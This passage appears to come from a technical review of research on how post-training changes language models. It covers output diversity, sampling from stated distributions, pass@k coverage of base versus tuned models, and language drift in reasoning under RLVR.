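The tuned models also avoided multiples of 10, a pattern that the base models didn't show. Leaving aside the two ends of the range, the base models chose these numbers about as often as a uniform random choice would, while the tuned models gave them between 0 and 12 per cent of the uniform probability. The tuned models seem to have learned that a round number doesn't look random. A base model might also avoid round numbers after a different prompt, but in this test tuning did more than strengthen an existing preference.

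*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares sampling from a distribution with describing it. When prompted to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o output A in all 200 calls. When prompted for the distribution itself, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.03 for description. Warning the model about its bias, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning either reduced the sampling distance only to between 0.43 and 0.50 or didn't reduce it.

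So a tuned model can retain information about a range of options that its own choices don't reflect. This is hard to classify as suppression or erasure because each choice is a single token, so prefilling the opening leaves the model nothing to continue.

GPT-4o has no public base model, so the same researchers also tested three open families:

| Model | Base, distance from target | Tuned, distance from target |
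|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good samplers either. All three failed on both targets with five unequal options, and on a 70–30 split the tuned Llama model came closer to the target than its base. But more training alone doesn't seem to cause the problem, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model and adds trillions of tokens without instructions, scored 0.17.

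The researchers also added different fractions of the tuning update to the base weights, with the same prompt throughout. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the update, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125 per cent of it. This is good evidence that the change in weights causes most of the difference. But the fully tuned model's distance in the table is higher, at 0.54, so the prompt may account for some of the gap there.

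### Olmo 3 from base model to assistant

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through every stage of post-training. They tested 13 versions: the base model; the Think model after each of three successive stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR); the Instruct model, which answers without a reasoning trace, after the same three stages; and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summarisation, programming, mathematics, following instructions, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

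They measured lexical diversity by counting distinct word sequences, with an adjustment for length. For logical diversity, they had a classifier judge whether one response implied or contradicted another. The other two measures use embeddings. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings e of K responses:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is

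$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by K. If all 16 responses are identical, V is 1. If they are all unrelated, it is 16.

This table shows how semantic diversity changed, averaged over the 15 tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Remaining diversity |
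|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The two assistants were trained with the same three methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the method alone can't explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by only two other models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources and had no traces. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that narrow SFT examples cause narrow output, although the two Olmo datasets also differ in other ways.

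Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the base model. Instruct's score of −38 therefore means that a second round of SFT, on broader data, recovered 24 points. This suggests the first round hadn't made the model unable to give varied answers, though the model may have learned some of this variety afresh from the roughly 2.2 million new examples.

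RL-Zero retained 93 per cent of its diversity, although reinforcement learning without a KL penalty should in theory collapse onto a few correct responses. This figure is an average over 15 tasks, and each RL-Zero model was trained on only some of them. The models trained on code retained less diversity on average (88 per cent) than those trained on following instructions (99 per cent). RL-Zero also gained much less from training than the other two models, solving 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

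The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. This fall could reflect a general increase in similarity rather than the loss of particular approaches, so it does not show that the number of approaches fell from three or four to two. Average semantic diversity was 0.32 in the base model and 0.12 in the Think model, which correspond to average similarities of 0.68 and 0.88. If every pair among 16 responses had a similarity of 0.68, the responses would form no groups, but the Vendi score would still be about 4.2. At a similarity of 0.88, it would be about 1.9.

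The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Their lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Final answers and reasoning traces

Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning traces before measuring anything, so their results describe only final answers. If a Think model tries four methods in one trace and four different ones in the next, but writes the same short solution both times, the two responses count as nearly identical. The fall to 38 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how many methods the model tried before answering. Karouzos and colleagues leave the diversity of reasoning paths to future work.

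They tested whether writing out a reasoning trace makes the answers converge. They prefilled the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered immediately. Accuracy dropped by between 8 and 32 per cent on every task with checkable answers for which they report it, but diversity stayed about the same. Story writing was a partial exception. Its semantic diversity rose by 0.046, which is small compared with the 0.34 that had been lost.

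Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time alone can't fix it. The first claim is reasonable, since the narrowing persists despite a large change in format, but the second goes further than their evidence. They tried one change to the response, an empty reasoning section, which isn't an obvious way to make a model consider alternatives. The tag experiments by Springer and colleagues show that narrow output doesn't always mean the network has lost the variety, although their model had learned the tags in pre-training.

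### Was the lost diversity mostly error?

A model that makes more mistakes will often give more varied answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. Tuning could therefore reduce diversity just by removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues, who associate this view with Lake and colleagues, tested it on tasks with checkable answers. They calculated semantic diversity for all the responses to a problem, then for only the correct ones. For example, if tuning reduces diversity by 0.20 among all responses and by 0.12 among correct ones, then 60 per cent of the drop persists among correct responses, and the rest comes from having fewer errors.

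The share that persists varies greatly between tasks. It is 83.4 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, so the objection is largely wrong there. The share is between 57 and 64 per cent on the mathematics tests. In programming, it is 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, where the objection is largely right.

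Even the HumanEval result depends on the measure. Sentence embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax instead, the Think model's correct solutions varied much less than those of the base and RL-Zero models. However, the figures they give come from different benchmarks (0.53 for Think on HumanEval, 0.89 for the others on MBPP).

Among correct answers, the Vendi score is about 1.7 for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the finished assistants on most of these tasks. This difference is small, but the true one is probably somewhat larger, because the score tends to be lower for a smaller group of equally similar responses. On GSM8K, the base model has only about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, compared with about 15 for the assistants.

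The remaining variety is useful when a researcher draws several responses to each problem and takes the most common answer. With 16 responses per GSM8K problem, this voting raises the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, mostly because the Think model's accuracy is already high and has little room to improve. The algebra problems allow a fairer comparison because RL-Zero and the Think model without its reasoning both start at about 49 per cent. Voting adds 15 points for RL-Zero, whose correct answers are twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

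Quality is harder to account for in open-ended tasks because responses can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, grouped responses to 120 open-ended prompts by meaning and measured the share of responses in the largest group. The median share was 0.38 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 for the tuned version. But an automatic judge scored the base model's responses 2.23 points lower on a ten-point scale. Even a representative response from the base model's largest group was worse than a single response from the tuned model.

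Raising the tuned model's temperature to 1.5 didn't help either. It lowered quality by 0.81 points, far more than the models gained from having more varied responses to choose from. Ahmed and Elafifi caution that their base model differed from the tuned one in general competence as well as in tuning, and that the judge may have marked it down for style because it answered without a chat format. The 2.23 points are therefore best read as an upper limit.

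The base model's variety can still be useful despite its low average quality if something can pick out the good responses. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), every base model produced more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than its tuned counterpart on all three measures of diversity. When a tuned model selected among a base model's continuations, the result was almost as varied as the base model's own output.

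### One answer that covers several

A tuned model's answers may also resemble each other because each one contains more information. For example, a base model asked about the causes of a war might name one cause per answer, and three different causes over several attempts. A tuned model that lists all three every time would score close to zero for diversity, but its users would learn more from a single answer.

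In an example from Ahmed and Elafifi, the tuned model answered "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times with the same framing, varying only the factors it listed, and nearly all of the answers fell into one group. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how similar the content is. Karouzos and colleagues found that response length doesn't explain why some Olmo models are more diverse than others, but this is inconclusive because a longer answer need not contain more ideas. A better test would count the distinct ideas in one tuned response and in a set of base responses of the same total length.

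For reasoning, listing several methods in one response is a poor substitute for trying different methods across attempts, because a response can name four methods without carrying out any of them. Sampling a model many times helps only if different attempts follow different methods far enough to find out which one works.

### What similarity scores measure

Most of these studies compare responses with embeddings, but *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to treat such scores with care. In that study, people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings for form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence did better on meaning, with a correlation of 0.61. One pair had an embedding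 similarity of 0.85 but an overall human rating of only 2 out of 5. Embeddings give a lot of weight to topic, which two answers to the same question share.

This helps to explain why researchers disagree about the stage at which tuning narrows a model. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO. Liu drew ten responses to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions for which all ten responses had enough word pairs in common to form a single group. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, that share was 0 per cent for the base model, 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4 per cent after DPO. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the convergence is already strong after SFT. They used embeddings to compare responses to open-ended questions, and found that average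 similarity after SFT was above 0.7 for most questions, with only modest increases later.

Both studies include Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1. Liu found a single group of responses for only 0.5 per cent of questions after all the stages of its training, while Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence after the first stage, SFT. The studies used different questions, but their different measures probably also contributed to the gap. In Liu's largest test, the share of questions with a single group was 40 per cent when responses were compared by word pairs and 79 per cent when the same responses were compared by embeddings. Fortier and colleagues also left base models out of their comparison of stages, so some of the similarity after SFT may come from the responses' shared topic.

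The random-choice tests point to a gradual change. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Together with the Olmo 3 results, this makes it unlikely that one training method is responsible for the change in every model.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that when tuning makes a model less uncertain about multiple-choice answers, the vocabulary of its explanations can become either more or less varied. Mahapatra argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) that tuning isn't the source of models' recognisable style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and compared their frequency in model output and human text. The table shows the ratio of model frequency to human frequency, averaged across the features.

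| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. Three of the four averages more than doubled. A few features with very large increases dominate the averages, so even OLMo's thirteenfold rise is not significant. The differences between the base models' output and human text are more informative because they show that some of the familiar style exists before post-training.

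Qiu and colleagues found that as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went from SFT to RLVR, their responses became more similar to each other in meaning but less similar in their use of headings and in how they began and ended. Across 18 current models, stock opening and closing phrases distinguished one model from another most clearly. A model's responses to a given prompt tend to open in similar ways that differ from other models' openings. The first two tokens alone could determine whether the Olmo 3 base model reasoned through a mathematics problem, so a fixed way of starting may restrict a model's reasoning as well as its style.

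### Narrow answers from base models

If a base model's output is a mixture of many sources, some of those sources may be narrow, and tuning could make a model repetitive just by selecting one of them. Fortier and colleagues tested this by giving three base models a prompt of the form "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B completed it with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87 per cent of Llama's completions called time a river. Olmo 3 7B called time a thief in 85 per cent of completions, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76 per cent.

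These models' weights hadn't changed, so the few added words must have caused the convergence, as the persona selection model would predict. A base model's measured diversity therefore depends on the prompt. A researcher who prompts it to imitate an assistant will find a smaller effect of tuning than one who lets it continue freely.

But the base models may have learned this narrowness from assistants. Olmo 3's mid-training included instruction data, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it was trained on more of this kind of text. The convergence also varied by topic. Llama's most common image for language, a bridge, made up only 21 per cent of completions.

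Fortier and colleagues then tested whether SFT can create a new preference. They fine-tuned the base Llama model on about 1,000 examples from the LIMA dataset and added one metaphor for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used an image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of its output. When the added metaphor was unlikely, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and still called time a river in 48 per cent of cases.

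They conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their own results the unlikely image did take hold once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The results support the narrower conclusion that a preference from pre-training needs much less data to become dominant than a new one does. That could explain why differently tuned models end up with similar clichés, but it doesn't make SFT harmless, because SFT still brought out the cliché in response to an ordinary request.

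SFT can also make a model's output more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt coincide. For a single token with distribution π, it is

$$c(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

The ratio of the model's value to the human value is 2 when the model has half as many effective options as people do. The study tested four models that developers had already tuned. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough real survey answers, the ratios for all four came close to 1. In programming, where the researchers scored pairs of solutions by similarity instead of exact matches, the initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved them towards 1 from both sides.

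Like the second round of SFT on Olmo 3, this shows that a model can regain variety after tuning has reduced it. But the new training data contained examples of that variety. To find out how much remained in the network, researchers have to restore it without supplying such examples.

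## Comparing which problems base and tuned models can solve

Sampling many responses to the same problem can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces, without changing its weights or giving it examples. To test whether tuning removes abilities, researchers therefore compare the pass@k of base and tuned models (the chance that at least one of k responses is correct) at both small and large k.

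Suppose that a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, while a tuned model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model is expected to solve 10 per cent of the problems and the tuned model 60 per cent. With nine attempts, the base model is expected to solve about 61 per cent at least once (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61). With 100 attempts, it is expected to solve nearly all of them, while the tuned model still solves 60 per cent. Tuning has made the average response six times as likely to be correct, but the model can no longer solve 40 per cent of the problems.

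### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained directly from these base models by RLVR. The base and RLVR models received the same prompts, with no worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. The RLVR models led at small k, but the base models generally overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

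Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The table tracks one run, with all scores given as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
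| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the model had lost almost no coverage, and on MATH-500 it had gained some. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, though only by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The claim that base models overtake tuned models on every benchmark is therefore too strong, at least up to k = 256. Coverage declined more clearly with further training. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

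Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, whereas a stronger penalty had preserved coverage in the small models Zhao and colleagues studied.

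Yue and colleagues go further and argue that every line of reasoning in the RLVR models already exists in the base models. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They also computed the base model's perplexity on RLVR responses to two problems:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and p_t is the probability that the base model assigns to token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A low perplexity means the text is predictable to the base model. The perplexities of the RLVR responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so a decisive step that the base model would almost never take may barely raise it. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability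 of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

Any such limit applies to RLVR, not to post-training in general. SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the whole pass@k curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B well above the base model's. Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in programming and in problems with images, but the starting models there had already been post-trained, so those comparisons don't test what the earlier tuning removed.

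### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. With enough attempts, a model can therefore get credit for problems it can't solve.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if its answer and its chain of thought are both correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result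 is more convincing because the base model can't have seen those problems in training. The RLVR model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

To check whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning. They took the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. This evidence suggests that luck explains little of the base model's coverage, although the AIME counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

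One response that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning helps explain the disagreement. The task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, given how many own each one. Qwen2.5-7B sets up an equation, gets a negative number of residents, and writes that there must be an error. Its second attempt ends in a contradiction. It then writes "Let's try a different approach" and reaches the correct answer, 73. So a base model can check a result and change its approach without any cue, at least in a response that people picked from 2,048 samples per problem. But the final attempt gives the total of the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, two errors that cancel. A strict judge will reject this response even though its method is acceptable. Part of the RLVR model's lead on CoT-pass@k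 may therefore come from making fewer slips rather than from methods that the base model lacks.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of the model's responses reason correctly. In large groups, GRPO's expected credit for a response with correct reasoning is then

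$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so correct reasoning becomes more common. However, β is an average over all flawed reasoning, and a particular shortcut that usually gives the right answer will gain too. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, a substantial fraction of the responses to easy training problems still contained flawed reasoning after accuracy on most of them had come close to 100 per cent.

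### Longer training and combined skills

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most RLVR runs are too short, or cover too few kinds of task, to produce anything new. The developers of ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run, take this view. According to Wen and colleagues, they found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged a loss in pass@k coverage. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that a later ProRL model lost more solvable questions than it gained. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported better pass@k than the starting model for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Luck is unlikely to explain that lead, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests.

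RLVR could also create abilities by combining skills the model already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with their arithmetic in scrambled symbols. They chained problems so that the result of one fed into the next, and applied RLVR to chains of three to five. The model learned to solve these when the earlier SFT data had included chains of two, but RLVR brought no improvement when the data had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part. As they point out, this is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine existing skills.

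Other studies suggest that the choice of training problems matters a great deal. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Training on problems that combine skills gives better results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69 per cent accuracy on three-part problems after training on two-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

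These are mostly gains in average accuracy, so the starting models might still have solved the same problems in several hundred attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions to the number game Countdown by drawing each one as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles and produced tree shapes that were absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones. The models seem to have reused familiar parts in new arrangements, which fits the finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that a base model may need only the parts of a reasoning pattern.

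### Tasks that require tools

Base models have seen a great deal of mathematics and code but far fewer records of a program calling tools and responding to the results, so one would expect post-training to add more on tool-use tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and tuned models on three sets of such tasks, with up to 128 attempts per task. The base models ran inside a harness, a program that gave them a simple system prompt and accepted loosely formatted tool calls.

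The base models often solved more tasks in the end. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

This is close to the invented example of a model that always solves some problems and never solves others. Larger base models overtook their tuned versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model did so after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one still hadn't after 128.

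Two choices favour the base models. Oh and colleagues turned off the tuned models' thinking mode, which removes a behaviour that post-training had taught them. They also used the harness only for base models, where it raised pass@32 on one benchmark from 15 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight models. The harness lowered the tuned models' scores, so using it for both wouldn't have been obviously fairer, but the results still reflect differences in setup as well as in weights.

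The "Sharpening Tax" of the title is the base model's value of the following quantity minus the tuned model's, with P_k standing for pass@k:

$$S=\frac{P_K-\dfrac{P_1+P_2+\cdots+P_{K-1}}{K-1}}{1-P_1}$$

The tax was positive at K = 128 in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. S measures how much a model gains from retries, so the base model did not necessarily solve more tasks in all 36. For example, a tuned model that solves 90 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and no more on retries has an S of zero, while a base model that climbs from 10 to 80 per cent has a positive S. The tax is then positive, although the tuned model solves more tasks at every k.

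Oh and colleagues also found a way to reduce the loss of coverage. During reinforcement learning, they raised the sampling temperature for problems that the model kept failing and lowered it for those it had mastered. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, had a pass@1 of 21 per cent and a pass@128 of 77 per cent. After ordinary training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, these were 47 and 55 per cent. After training with the adjusted temperatures, they were 61 and 70 per cent. Some of the lost coverage was therefore due to how samples were drawn during training.

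These experiments used open models with at most 35 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues leave open whether the much heavier reinforcement learning at leading companies enables models to do things their base models could not.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar language

If RLVR produces something new, the change may show in the model's language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study cases where a model's chain of thought becomes nonstandard or seemingly meaningless. They prove that RLVR on final answers puts no upper limit on this drift, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded. SFT does limit it, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed distribution of text. The proof shows only that drift can happen, but they propose that it does happen when RLVR targets behaviour that can't be drawn out of the base model.

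The study trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five RLVR runs and five SFT runs each. To measure legibility, it showed three other small models part of a chain of thought, without the question, and had them guess the answer it led to. In the table, a negative difference means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT. The base scores count both the first and last answer in a response, because the base models often went on to write more questions.

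| Model | Base accuracy | After RLVR | After SFT | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with matching accuracy. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Its language didn't drift. Sullivan and Koller take Llama and Gemma's large relative gains in accuracy as a clear sign of new behaviour.

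That inference is weak. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 10 to 43 per cent while pass@256 fell. A model can therefore improve greatly on single attempts without learning to solve anything new, and a base model that is right 8 per cent of the time may solve many of the problems in a few hundred attempts. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the link between difficulty and drift.

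Drift is still evidence against the claim that RLVR models only repeat what the base model would have written. Models from separate RLVR runs on the same Llama or Gemma model had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs did, so the RLVR runs seem to have drifted in different directions. But new wording doesn't imply a new method, since a model could do familiar arithmetic in very odd sentences. A better test would sample the base model many times on the same problems and compute its perplexity on the drifted reasoning. If the base model never solved a problem that the RLVR model solves reliably, and assigned very low probability to the key steps, that would be strong evidence of a new ability.

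### Several correct solutions to one problem

A model can keep its full coverage and still lose most of its methods. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, measured this in database queries, where the structure of a query shows how it solves the problem. For example, one query may join two tables and another may filter one table with a nested query. They drew 128 responses per question and counted U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies among k of them:

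$$U@k=\sum_s\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here n is the number of responses and c_s is the number of correct ones that use strategy s. This applies the pass@k formula to each strategy separately and adds up the results.

Moussa and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on questions about real-world databases. GRPO raised its accuracy but lowered pass@128 from 74 to 68 per cent. With MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard questions, pass@128 stayed at 74 per cent and the model found an average of 6.2 correct strategies per question. With their method, EliteReplay, it reached 75 per cent and found 9.1. One model can therefore find nearly 50 per cent more correct strategies than another with almost the same pass@128.

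Before training, EliteReplay has the base model search for different correct solutions to each question and stores them in an archive. During GRPO, a small additional loss trains the model to keep giving these solutions a high probability. When Moussa and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the archive before running ordinary GRPO, the number of strategies fell to 3.0, the same as with GRPO alone.

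EliteReplay kept 62 per cent of the base model's correct strategies, compared with 34 to 39 per cent for the other methods. Training did not necessarily destroy the missing strategies. A second set of 128 responses from the base model would also miss some of its rarest strategies, and a strategy missing from 128 responses may only be suppressed.

The lost variety has practical consequences when a question is ambiguous. "Employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. On AmbiQT, a set of questions with two valid readings each, Moussa and colleagues measured how often 128 responses included a correct query for both:

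| Model | Questions with both readings covered |
|---|---|
| Base | 37.0% |
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best of the other diversity-preserving methods | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |

A set of queries can cover both readings even if the model hasn't detected the ambiguity, because each query may use only one of them. But a model that always uses the same reading will fail every user who meant the other. The experiments cover only one base model and one kind of task.

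### Base models without worked examples

Base models lead in some comparisons even with a modest number of attempts. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On GSM8K without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 91 per cent, about 33 points more than the instruction-tuned one. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the gap was 31 points.

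These scores are pass@20, but the base and tuned models generated their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used CoT decoding, which starts each response with a different one of the most probable first tokens and then always picks the most likely next token. For the tuned models, they used ordinary random sampling, which can begin nearly every response the same way. Since the first tokens alone can nearly double a base model's accuracy, this difference could account for much of the gap. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison using the same decoding method for both to future work.

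Worked examples also remove most of the gap. With eight examples, Llama 3 70B solved 95 per cent of school mathematics problems as a base model and 92 per cent after tuning. The tuned model solved under 60 per cent without examples, but it has probably not lost the ability to solve the rest, because it can solve most of them when given examples. The prompt format or the way the grader extracts answers is a more likely cause. On MATH-500, changing the grader cut the base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B and changed which version was ahead for Kimi-K2.

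Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually outperform tuned models on medical calculations, with especially large gaps for two small models from different families. However, those two base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests an error in the data. The safest conclusion is that large base models can do very well on such tests with a suitable decoding method.

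### What a base model's mistakes show

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to assessing base models' reasoning by prompting them. Pre-training rewards plausible text, which can include wrong answers. For example, a textbook may print an incorrect solution to explain the mistake. If a base model continues a question with "C. The answer is incorrect because", a program that reads only the letter records a failure of reasoning. A wrong answer may therefore show that the model can't solve the problem, or only that its continuation wasn't an attempt to solve it. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound.

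They argue that correct answers can be equally misleading. In one experiment, they gave 13 base models two kinds of argument:

- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"
- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,"

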